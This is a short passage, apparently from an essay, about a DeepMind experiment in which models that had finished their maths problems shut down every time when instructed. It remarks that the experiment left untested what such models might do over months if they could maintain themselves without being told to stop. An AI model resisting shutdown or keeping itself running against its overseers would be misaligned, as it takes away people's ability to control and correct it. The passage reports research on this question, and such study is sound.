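In DeepMind's last condition, the models had finished their maths problems, which was the closest any of these experiments came to a machine with nothing left to do. The models shut down every time, but they had an instruction to do so. The experiment did not test what they would have done over the following months if they had been able to maintain themselves and nobody had told them to stop or to carry on.
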